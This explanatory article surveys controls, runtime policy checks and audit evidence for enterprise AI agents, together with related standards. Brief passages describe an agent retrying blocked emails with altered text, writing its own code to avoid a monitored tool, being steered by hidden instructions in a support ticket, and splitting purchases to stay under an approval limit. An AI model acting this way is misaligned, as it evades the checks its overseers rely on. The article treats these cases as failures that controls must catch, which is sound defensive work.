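# Controls and audit evidence for enterprise AI agents

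## What a control is, and why agents strain the usual ones

An enterprise AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in a company's systems through tools, with limited human intervention. Such agents place orders, send messages, and edit or delete records. A control is a mechanism or procedure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action. Audit evidence is a record from which someone can check whether a control existed, ran and had its intended effect. Both ideas come from accounting and computer security, where companies have long applied them to staff and ordinary software. Most proposals for applying them to agents date from 2025 and 2026, and most are preprints or vendor projects.

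*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical incident. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential information. The company must find out what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that in most deployed systems, nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

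Logs often omit information an auditor needs. If a log shows a database query but not its arguments or the data it returned, nobody can tell whether the disclosed information came from that query. Or suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and the agent tried again with altered text, which a person then approved. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent got around the check or no email was blocked.

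### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors sort controls by when they act. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026), a guide for public bodies, uses a purchase as its example. A supervisor's approval before the purchase is a preventive control. Before paying, accounting staff compare the order, the invoice and the delivery record, which is a detective control. Resolving any mismatch is a corrective control.

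The same types apply to the agent's email. A preventive control, such as an approval gate, would hold any email to an outside address until a person approves it. A detective control would compare the messages the mail server delivered with the approvals on file each night and send an alert for any message that lacks one. As a corrective control, the security team would withdraw the agent's access to the mail tool and rewrite the rule that let the unapproved message through. Auditors assess whether the controls exist where the company needs them and whether they work, so auditing itself belongs to none of these types.

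Much of the writing on agents concerns one kind of preventive control, the runtime check, which can allow, block, change, delay or escalate an action before it takes effect. A log can record that an agent sent an email, but it can't stop the email from being sent. A log becomes part of a control only when a person or program reads it and acts on what it contains.

The opposite failure, a block without a record, is easier to overlook. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports one found while testing Oathpost, a control system for agents that Shaw built. An example policy included a rule that capped a search tool at 100 results per call. When a call contained an integer of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, one of the system's four checking programs never consulted the policy. Under the strict setting, it refused the call without recording a decision. Under the lenient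 setting, it did not stop the call, and only a counter of missing evidence went up.

The strict outcome was safe for that one call, but an auditor could not tell from the decision log whether any rule had applied, which one it was, or how often the agent had tried. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines audit evidence as information that is verifiable and relevant to the requirements under audit, so an unrecorded refusal cannot serve as evidence.

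### The path of one tool call

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as "send email", and supply its arguments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* separates two components that stand between such a request and its effect. A policy decision point determines whether the policy permits the request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. Security engineers designed this division for people and programs requesting access to data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the enforcement point to the action, so that it can stop an agent from sending an email even when the agent has lawful access to the customer records.

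In Oathpost, as Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes it, a call passes through roughly these steps:

1. The language model produces a tool call with a recipient, a text and an attachment. So far this is only output, and nothing outside the agent has changed.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call before the tool runs and sends a description of it to the decision point. The description covers the agent's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, the destination where it is known, and some counts of recent calls.
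3. The decision point evaluates the rules. They may cover which tools the role can use, which destinations are acceptable, how many calls per minute the agent can make, and on whose behalf it is acting.
4. The decision point writes its decision to the log, and only then answers: allow, deny, or require approval.
5. The enforcement point forwards the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person. If it forwards the call, the mail server sends the message, and the action has its effect.

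Step 4 comes before step 5, so the log records decisions, not deliveries. If the decision point crashes just after writing "allow", the log will show a permitted email that the agent may never have sent. A designer must also decide what happens when no answer arrives. A system that fails closed refuses the call, and one that fails open lets it run, preferably marking it as unchecked. Oathpost fails open unless the operator changes the setting.

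The enforcement point can sit in several places, and different information is available at each. A wrapper inside the agent's program can inspect every argument but, in Oathpost, not the network address the call will reach. A network proxy can inspect the address and the content of the request but not the tool's definition. A gateway, which is a separate service that tool calls pass through, can enforce rules about particular resources. However, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, it may not have information about the agent's task or whether untrusted text prompted the call. The agent can bypass any of these controls if it has another route to the tool, as when a company puts a gateway in front of its mail server but leaves the mail password where the agent can read it.

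### Hashes, hash chains and signatures

The log from step 4 is useful later only if nobody has altered it, and designers rely on some standard cryptography for that.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find a different input that gives that string. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. The company's authorization server issues and records permissions, called grants, and the grant for an email includes the hash of the attachment that a person approved. If the two hashes match, the file that left the company is the file the person approved.

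A hash chain extends the fingerprint to a whole log. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, written in a fixed format, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Changing entry 40 changes its hash, so every later hash stops matching. This protects integrity, meaning that recorded entries have not changed since they were written, but not completeness, meaning that every relevant event is in the log. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund moments before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the shorter chain still verifies, and nothing in it shows that a refund is missing.

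A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's owner signed exactly that record. A signed receipt is a signed record of one decision or action, which a customer or regulator can verify without trusting the company's database. An agent that signs its own log can still sign a false entry, so Zhao asks who wrote each record and who could have changed it. The most useful record for checking an agent's log is one written by a component that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.

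### Why agents strain existing controls

Nothing described so far is specific to AI. Companies already use gateways, approval steps and protected logs for ordinary software. In a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, NIST (2026) asked the public what new problems agents bring compared with that software. Recent papers describe several.

An agent's behaviour is not fixed at release. Conventional automation follows a set sequence, so a company that tests and approves the program has in effect approved what it will do. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that this does not hold for agents, because an agent chooses its actions in response to inputs that no test suite lists in advance. The same agent may also do the same task differently on different runs. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, report runs that range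 from a handful of steps to thousands. They add that an agent able to write code could write its own function for sending email and so avoid the tool that the company monitors, though they note that most enterprise agents in use cannot run code without restriction.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email to an outside address, but doing one after the other may leak data. A reviewer who looks at either step alone won't see the leak. Ordinary access control grants or withholds each permission separately, so it cannot forbid the combination without forbidding one of the parts. An employee with both permissions could leak the data too, but the employee usually knows what the rule is for, while a hidden instruction in a support ticket may steer an agent into the sequence. Kaptein and colleagues propose a check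 that takes the earlier steps into account. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it establishes that such sequences can get past existing controls but not how often they do.

Authority passes to agents through a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents involved in a task. For example, a person asks a planning agent for something, the planning agent hands part of the work to a second agent, and that agent calls a tool which calls another service. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that existing policy software reduces the chain to a single member, usually the most recent caller. The software can then confirm that the caller may use the tool, but not whether the person at the start of the chain could have authorized this use of it. Logs can also omit earlier members of the chain, who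 may be responsible for the action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the log shows that one agent called an outside service and received sensitive data, but not that another agent had started the task.

The remaining difficulty is the number of actions to review. Human approval is the obvious control for an unpredictable agent, but it works only while reviewers have time to look at what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who trust the machine's output too readily, or who check less carefully as requests repeat until they approve by reflex. Adding more reviews can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the busier system can be more dangerous.

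*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents mishandling users' files and found that the user's own review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned this control off by switching on automatic approval, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval succeeds.

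### Measures and positions

Frameworks for controlling agents answer these difficulties in different ways, and three measures make them comparable.

Scope is the set of actions, agents, people and stages of use that a framework governs. A rule about outgoing email has a narrow scope, while a management standard that covers a company's whole use of AI has a wide one.

Enforceability is how far engineers can turn a requirement into a check that gives the right result and that the agent cannot bypass. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, looks for three conditions: software can observe the event before it happens, the rule leaves little to judgement, and a later review would come too late to stop the harm. The rule "No attachment leaves the company without a grant" meets these conditions fairly well, but "Treat customers fairly" does not, however important it is.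 Koch warns that a company can meet every requirement of even a broad governance framework and still run an agent with no useful runtime checks.

Assurance is how strongly the evidence supports a claim that the controls worked. A settings file with an approval step is weak evidence that a person approves every external email, because it shows how someone configured the agent but doesn't record any emails. A recorded approval for each email, matched against a complete delivery log that the agent does not write, is much stronger evidence.

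There are four competing views on where a company should start. Advocates of certifiable control lists want it to adopt a published set of requirements and have an independent assessor test it against them. Advocates of runtime checks, including Tallam, want software to judge every action before it takes effect, based on the agent's plan, its delegated authority and what it has already done. Nian and colleagues would start with evidence, arguing that nobody can hold an agent system to account unless an auditor can reconstruct its actions from trustworthy records. Telukunta and colleagues argue that single agents, groups of interacting agents, teams of people and agents, and automated fleets fail in different ways and need different controls.

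## How a written requirement becomes a control with evidence

Someone has to turn a written policy into a rule that software or a person can apply to a particular action. Companies write most policies for employees, who know what counts as a purchase and whom to ask for approval, but software needs those details spelled out. Koch proposes five steps for converting a policy: extract the objective, write it as a structured control, judge whether software can enforce it while the agent runs, assign it to a layer of the system, and name the evidence and the owner.

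Koch's example is a procurement agent. It searches catalogues of approved vendors, looks up contract terms, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders, and writes to vendors and to the people who approve purchases. The company has five requirements for it:

- Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.
- Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval.
- The agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement.
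- Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable.
- Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable.

The EUR 5,000 limit is Koch's illustration. The standards behind the example, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST risk framework, state general objectives and set no such figure.

### From a sentence to a tuple

The first step is to find the objective behind the rule. For the spending limit, it is presumably that nobody commits a large sum unless an accountable person has agreed to it. The second step is to rewrite the rule as a tuple, an ordered list with seven entries:

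κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is the person or agent acting, x is the type of action, and r is the resource or outside effect that needs protection. φ is the precondition, and δ is the decision to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action. ε is the evidence, and o is the accountable owner.

Koch writes out the approved-vendor rule in this form but gives only the type of check and the evidence for the spending limit. The other entries in the middle column below are one reasonable way to complete it. An approval token is a code that the approval system issues when a person approves a request.

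| Entry | Purchases above EUR 5,000 | Approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Actor (a) | Procurement agent, acting for the employee who requested the purchase | Procurement agent |
| Action (x) | Issue a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| Resource (r) | The company money that the order commits | The vendor record |
| Precondition (φ) | The order total is above EUR 5,000 | The vendor is on the approved list |
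| Decision (δ) | Escalate: hold the order until an authorized person approves it, and deny it if that person refuses | Allow if the precondition holds, otherwise deny |
| Evidence (ε) | Approval token, requester's identity, time, and an entry in an unalterable approval log | Signed record of the vendor lookup, the decision and the order |
| Owner (o) | Head of procurement | Procurement department |

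Completing the table raises questions that the original sentence leaves open, such as whether the total includes tax, who counts as an authorized person, and whether an approval still holds if the agent later changes the quantity. An employee could ask a colleague when the case came up, but an engineer has to answer these questions before the agent places its first order.

The tuple has no entry for what happens when the control fails. *The Implementation Gap* (Janssen, 2026) describes a control index that gives each control a failure mode as well as an owner and required evidence. The extra entry would be useful here because an approval gate that fails open would let every large order through during an outage. Janssen developed the index through a consultancy that sells AI governance services, an interest the paper discloses.

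### Which requirements software can enforce

For the third step, Koch provides a rubric of six criteria. They include the enforceability conditions already mentioned (timing, observability before the action, and a determinate rule that takes little judgement to apply), how reversible a mistake is, and how clear the evidence would be.

Timing and reversibility make the two purchasing rules strong candidates for a runtime check. It is too late to discover that nobody approved an order once the vendor has accepted it and shipped the goods. Unfair ranking, by contrast, usually shows up only over many rankings, and the company can correct the method later, although a supplier may have lost contracts in the meantime.

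The order total and vendor ID are in the tool call, and the approved vendor list is in a database, so a control can check the purchasing rules before the order is placed. Judging fairness requires information that no single call contains, such as how the agent treated comparable suppliers last month.

The spending rule is determinate because 7,200 is either above 5,000 or it isn't. "Fair" could mean that the cheapest bid always wins or that new suppliers get a reasonable chance, and those two readings can conflict. A rule about a difficult decision can still be easy to enforce. Approving a purchase may take a lot of judgement, but a person supplies it, and the software only has to determine whether the purchase needs approval.

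The last criterion is the evidence a control produces. Each approval leaves one record for one order, while an audit of rankings produces statistics that two auditors may interpret differently.

Koch rates the vendor and spending rules high, system access high to medium, attributable actions medium to high, and fair ranking low. The rubric has no points or weights, and Koch calls the criteria heuristic, so two engineers could rate the same requirement differently.

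Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reduce the judgement to four yes-or-no questions. Can software observe the event before or as it happens (O)? Is the rule clear enough to decide automatically (D)? Can an intervention come in time without defeating the task (T)? Could someone reconstruct afterwards whether the rule held (A, for attestability)? They combine the answers as follows:

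- candidate for a runtime check, if O ∧ D ∧ T
- audit first, if A ∧ ¬(O ∧ D ∧ T)

A requirement like fair ranking fails on D. Koch and Wellbrock think such a requirement is sound, but that engineers who try to enforce it at runtime have often put it in the wrong place. One weakness of the test is that A does not appear in the first line, so a rule can qualify for a runtime check even if the check would leave nothing for an auditor to examine, like the unrecorded refusals in Oathpost. Koch's rubric avoids this by including clarity of evidence as a criterion.

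### Placing the control

In the fourth step, the company assigns each requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer covers the objective, the thresholds and the exceptions, including who may raise the EUR 5,000 limit. The design-time layer covers what engineers set before the agent runs, such as its tools and credentials. The runtime layer covers checks and approval gates, and the assurance layer covers audits and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default, though this adds to the approval fatigue that makes reviewers careless.

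Most of the five requirements need more than one layer. For the vendor rule, engineers restrict the agent to the approved vendor directory at design time, and a runtime check compares the vendor's ID with the list before the order goes out. Engineers limit system access similarly, issuing narrow credentials at design time and authorizing particular tools and actions at runtime. The evidence for the access limits is the list of permissions issued, the access logs and the log of denied actions. To make actions attributable, the system has to record them at runtime, but storing and replaying those records is part of the assurance layer.

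Fair ranking has no runtime check. The company designs the ranking method carefully, audits the results periodically and has people review exceptions. The evidence is the audit report, a standard template for explaining rankings and a register of exceptions.

Koch and Wellbrock give two examples of what goes wrong when engineers attach a check badly. In one, the agent reads an outdated vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved, because the vendor check was not set to run when the order was sent. In the other, a crude rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one the company needs for a legitimate emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception process.

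### The record an approval should leave

The fifth step is to name the evidence and the owner. Koch's evidence for the spending rule includes the identity of the person who requested the purchase but does not list the identity of the person who approved it. Koch and Wellbrock ask for a fuller record, which they call the minimum action-evidence bundle. It has seven elements and applies to any action with consequences outside the agent. For an invented order of six laptops costing EUR 7,200, the bundle could look like this:

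| Element of the bundle | Entry for the laptop order |
|---|---|
| Delegated identity and authority scope | The agent's service account, acting for a named employee, with permission to draft orders but not to approve them |
| Policy identifier and decision record | Spending rule, version 3; decision: escalate |
| Pre-action state reference | Hash of the department's budget at that moment, version of the vendor list, approval status "none" |
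| Proposed action and resolved parameters | Issue purchase order; vendor ID, six laptops, EUR 7,200 |
| Mediation outcome and exception path | Approved; approval token, approver's identity, time; no exception used |
| External side-effect handle | Order number in the purchasing system |
| Trace linkage and optional attestation | Identifier of the agent's full run and, if needed, proof that the check ran |

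Suppose the record contains the approval token but neither the approver's identity nor the state reference. Koch and Wellbrock describe a similar "evidence-poor" case. The auditor can establish that the approval system issued a token but, without the approver's identity, can't tell whether that person had the authority to approve EUR 7,200 or was the same employee who wanted the laptops.

Without the state reference, the auditor cannot tell whether the budget covered the order or whether the vendor was on the approved list when the agent sent it. The company couldn't prove that the purchase was proper, even if it was. Rerunning the rule with today's budget and list may give a different answer, and the record wouldn't show why.

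In the general case Nian and colleagues describe, an auditor who checks a precise rule against a record finds that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. The fields in the record determine which rules the auditor can decide. The incomplete laptop record shows compliance with "an approval token must exist" but is not enough to decide "someone other than the requester must approve," so an auditor who tests only for the token will report no problem.

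*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested automated checks on gaps of this kind, using 64 synthetic cases in eight record formats. The test removed evidence of authority, such as delegation chains and the identities of approvers, from eight cases. Three simple checks, which looked only for a trace, a ledger entry or a valid format, accepted all eight records as sufficient. Two stricter checks, one requiring four kinds of document and the other applying validation rules specific to each format, rejected all eight.

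The simple checks failed almost directly because of their design, since a check that never reads a field can't detect that it's missing. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who treats having a log as proof of control. It doesn't show how often real companies' records have such gaps, because Solozobov constructed both the cases and the correct answers.

### Policy Cards and AGL-1

Koch's tuple is a design aid that people fill in during a review. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that software can read, attached to one agent in one setting. The file has ten sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, a mapping to outside standards, and references. The controls section contains the rules. In this format, the spending limit might read:

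```
id:                 AR-PO-ESCALATE-5000
subject:            agent
action:             issue_purchase_order
resource:           purchase_order
condition:          amount_eur > 5000 AND approval_valid == false
effect:             require_escalation
evidence_required:  approval_token, approver_id, budget_snapshot
```

The effect must be to allow, deny or require escalation. Most of these fields correspond to entries in Koch's tuple, but in Mavračić's printed schema the evidence field is optional and the required owner is the owner of the whole card. A rule can therefore be valid without evidence or an owner of its own.

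A validator program checks each card before the company deploys the agent. It confirms that all the sections are present and that every rule has a permitted effect. It also confirms that the monitoring section includes the evidence fields the rules refer to, and that the company keeps its logs for at least the interval between reviews. A card can pass these checks and still contain poor rules.

Mavračić gives an example of a card containing rules for a bank's payments agent. One rule allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to familiar payees. A second escalates payments that look risky, including first payments of 1,000 or more to a new payee. A third denies payments when, for example, the customer has failed an identity check or the payee is under sanctions. A low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee matches none of the three. Another rule may cover it, since these are only a selection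 from the card, but none of the validator checks in the paper tests for gaps between rules. The card also needs a gateway or similar software to apply it, and Mavračić leaves translation into existing policy languages to future work.

Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, starts from the evidence. AGL-1 is a reference model for a governance layer shared by all of a company's AI systems. It divides the work into seven areas of control and lists the minimum evidence for each:

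| Area of control | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Identity-aware retrieval (who may look up what) | Query, identity of user or agent, access decision, source IDs and versions, reason for the decision |
| Policy enforcement | Policy ID and version, attributes evaluated, decision, time, any exception or approval record |
| Provenance (where an output came from) | Source history, model and prompt details, policy and retrieval decisions, memory events, tool calls, approval state, hash or location of the output |
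| Memory | Owner, source, type, who may write, who may read, retention rule, corrections, expiry date, rollback reference |
| Knowledge integrity | Authority of the source, freshness, index coverage, conflicts, superseded documents, staleness alerts |
| Agent execution | Agent identity, plan steps, tool calls, inputs and outputs, approval state, result, exceptions, rollback or repair |
| Monitoring across systems | Inventory coverage, control effectiveness, violation rate, retrieval quality, grounding, drift, incidents, adoption, business outcomes |

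AGL-1 covers matters that the spending rule leaves out, such as whether the agent relied on an old price list or an error in its memory. It is less exact about approvals. Its minimum for agent execution includes an "approval state", which a system could record as "approved" without naming the approver. A company using these lists would benefit from adding the approver's identity and the state reference from the minimum action-evidence bundle. Sure describes AGL-1 as a reference model and reports no measurements of it.

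### Whether the control keeps the meaning of the requirement

A precise rule can be narrower than the requirement it came from. Suppose the procurement agent needs EUR 8,000 of equipment and places two EUR 4,000 orders, perhaps only because two offices need deliveries. Neither order exceeds the limit, so no one approves the purchase, and every record shows that the agent complied. The company could add up all orders to the same vendor over 30 days, but that would also hold small, unrelated orders for approval. Koch lists this risk, under the name policy fidelity, first among the things an evaluation of the method should measure.

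*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent. Its instructions forbid it to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software cannot reliably tell what counts as asking, so the paper suggests a rule that software can apply, which is to block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" has surely asked for compensation, but would get none under that rule.

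The same study gives the closest available estimate of how many written requirements software can enforce. The researchers examined 126 requirements for three test agents (the airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant) and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks. The rest mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. The share is probably lower for written policies in general, because Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and chose two of the few with verifiable rules, and a language model wrote the rules for the medical assistant.

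*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. For 83% of them, a computer system could observe whether the agent followed the rule, but only about a quarter of those observable rules specified every command and file needed to write a check. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" omits the command that runs the tests. Another 9% of the observable rules depended on the current task, including one that forbids the agent to update software dependencies "without approval".

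Much of the gap arises because the two studies measured different things. Hong and colleagues asked whether an engineer who knew the agent's tools could build a check, whereas Zheng and colleagues asked whether the text of the rule was enough on its own. People supply most of the missing details in Koch's second step. The comparison suggests that many requirements can be enforced only after someone who knows the system has filled in the action, the resource and the precondition.

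Language models could do some of that work, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cautions that existing tools usually have a model do the translation and do not validate the result. Ideally, the written policy and the formal rule would give the same decision in every situation the system could reach, but nobody can check this directly while the written policy is ambiguous. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a partial remedy called back-translation, which turns each formal rule back into ordinary language so it can be compared with the original. The researchers applied it to 1,148 rules drawn from 714 sentences about conventional software, such as a health-record system. This comparison could catch a rule that misstates its source, but not the problem of split orders, where the rule matches the sentence but the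 sentence falls short of the objective.

Neither Koch's paper nor *Beyond Task Success* reports a deployment or experiment, and later work has built on them more than it has tested them. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) turns the attestability question into a procedure that checks a record one property at a time, such as who acted and under which policy. The procedure ran on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents, but Solozobov states that this trial is not external validation. Janssen reviewed 35 documents and found that none of the prescriptive frameworks among them, including the control index, had been empirically tested.

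No test of Koch's tuple or rubric appears to have been published by early December 2026. A basic, inexpensive test would be to give several engineers the same requirements and see whether they write equivalent tuples and choose the same layers. Koch and Wellbrock call for a similar study of their own four questions and evidence bundle.

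## The case for standards and certifiable control lists

Some of a company's duties involve no tool call, so engineers cannot enforce them by attaching rules to an agent's tool calls. Software can hold a purchase order until someone approves it, but people have to decide who answers for the procurement agent, teach staff when to distrust the agent, and calm a supplier who received the wrong order. An outsider can check whether they did these things only by reading documents and asking questions. Advocates of control lists therefore want the published requirements to cover the organization as well as its software.

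The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has 51 active requirements, 15 of which come under accountability. These include appointing a lead for security breaches, vetting the suppliers of underlying models, and reviewing the applicable laws every six months. Few of these 15 could run as a check on a single action. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops the standard, attached the release to *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

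A common list also saves each buyer and insurer from writing its own. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that a recognized standard lets underwriters compare applicants and gives companies definite targets. It also gives an insurer grounds to contest a claim if the company let its certification lapse. They cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests that underwriters have little information to judge by, though it doesn't measure how wrong they are, because the two surveys covered different people and questions. The paper discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC.

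Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a precedent. Property insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. No law required manufacturers to meet its standards at first, but electrical codes later required some products to be certified by approved bodies. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous arcing, and the US electrical code required such devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though much else changed in those years, so the standard can't account for the whole decline. Agents also change far more often than circuit breakers, and Trout and colleagues accept that a standard for agents would need much faster revision.

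### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures through which a company governs its use of AI. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, make sure its staff are competent, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the company must justify which it applies. Outside certifiers such as Bureau Veritas audit companies against the standard.

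An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not any particular agent. An auditor may confirm that the company has a procedure for testing its procurement agent without trying to make the agent place an unapproved order. The standard requires reliability testing but, as Trout and colleagues point out, sets no minimum score. Because it is this general, it suits almost any company and seldom needs revision.

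The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary and does not lead to certification. Its four functions are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the setting and its risks), Measure (testing) and Manage (the response). A companion profile suggests specific actions for generative AI. The framework may still carry legal weight in the United States. Trout and colleagues note that US courts deciding what counts as reasonable cybersecurity rarely cite ISO's security standard and usually turn to NIST's, and they expect courts to do the same for AI. They also say that a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself, though the documents a company prepared for certification could help its defence.

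Neither framework was written for agents, but more specific guidance has followed. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from NIST's existing security catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Two of the five proposed uses involve agents, one covering a single agent and the other a group of agents working together. NIST's draft guidance on documentation is less helpful because it covers only datasets and models. Zhao notes that it leaves whole systems to future work, so a company could follow it fully without describing its approval gate.

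Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, and set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. It also covers technical controls throughout the agent's life cycle, and information and training for its users. Like the NIST framework, it is voluntary guidance, so companies that follow it don't receive a certificate that a buyer could ask for.

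### Two lists with testable controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that also runs a public register of cloud and AI providers, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover 18 domains, from auditing to managing employees' devices. The matrix assigns duties by role. For example, a vendor that builds a procurement agent is an application provider and is responsible for the controls in its product, while the company that buys the agent is an AI customer and is responsible for the controls in its own organization. This addresses a common gap, in which each side assumes the other has restricted the agent's permissions.

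The matrix's output-validation control, AIS-09, applies to agents as well as other AI systems. It essentially requires the company to check what the system produces and catch invalid output before anyone relies on it. Trout and colleagues found that the control prescribes no particular method. For the procurement agent, convincing evidence would include the validation rules, test results, and a sample of the output the rules rejected.

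The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives assessors procedures for judging how a company has implemented each control, and the matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year. However, a provider can appear in the public register without such an assessment. Some providers answer a questionnaire about themselves, and others obtain certification from a third party, so a buyer should check which kind of listing a vendor has.

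AIUC-1 is narrower and more specific. Its requirement D003 is that a company prevent tool calls from carrying out unauthorized actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions outside the agent's intended scope. AIUC separates the controls a company should have from those it may add, and gives the evidence for each in an example about an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund:

| Control under D003 | Evidence | Status |
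|---|---|---|
| Authorize and validate tool calls, for example by allowing only approved tools and checking the arguments before a call runs | Authorization and validation settings | Should |
| Limit the rate and value of what the agent does on its own | Rate or transaction limits | Should |
| Monitor and log tool calls | Tool-call records | Should |
| Have a person approve sensitive operations | Approval workflow | May |

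Under a companion requirement, D004, outside experts must test these controls at least every three months by trying to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data or exceed its scope. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces an earlier release, the evidence is a report with the risks tested, method, findings, and deadlines for fixing any faults.

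For AIUC-1 certification, auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls. One of them, BSI, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. The controls are reviewed every year and the tests every quarter. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already on its register could also display an AIUC-1 certification there, so buyers can look up the certification alongside a company's existing entry.

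### How the four lists treat hallucination

Trout and colleagues compare the four lists on a single fault, hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. For example, an agent that invents a refund policy can commit a company to refunds it never meant to offer.

| List | Treatment of hallucination | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not mentioned; the company must define and document its own measures for checking the system | Required for certification |
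| NIST AI RMF | Named as a risk in the generative AI profile, with suggested safeguards and measurements | Voluntary |
| AI Controls Matrix | Covered by the general control on output validation, with references to further resources | Assessed by an auditor |
| AIUC-1 | Has its own controls, such as citations for users and filters that compare an answer with its sources | Required, with outside tests every quarter |

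The last row describes a performance-based standard, which makes certification depend on how well the system does in tests. Trout and colleagues compare this with measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether the car has brakes. Buyers learn more from the measurement if they know the pass mark. Trout and colleagues report that AIUC-1 certification requires meeting certain benchmarks, but the hallucination and tool-call requirements in the July 2026 release contain no scores. A buyer would need the test report to see how many failures the assessor accepted.

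Detail also has drawbacks. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which keeps it relevant to current attacks but means companies have to comply with requirements that keep changing. Two vendors with certificates from different quarters may have met different requirements.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act makes some of these duties law for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it.

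These duties are general. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A log of every prompt might meet Article 12 and still omit the approver's identity.

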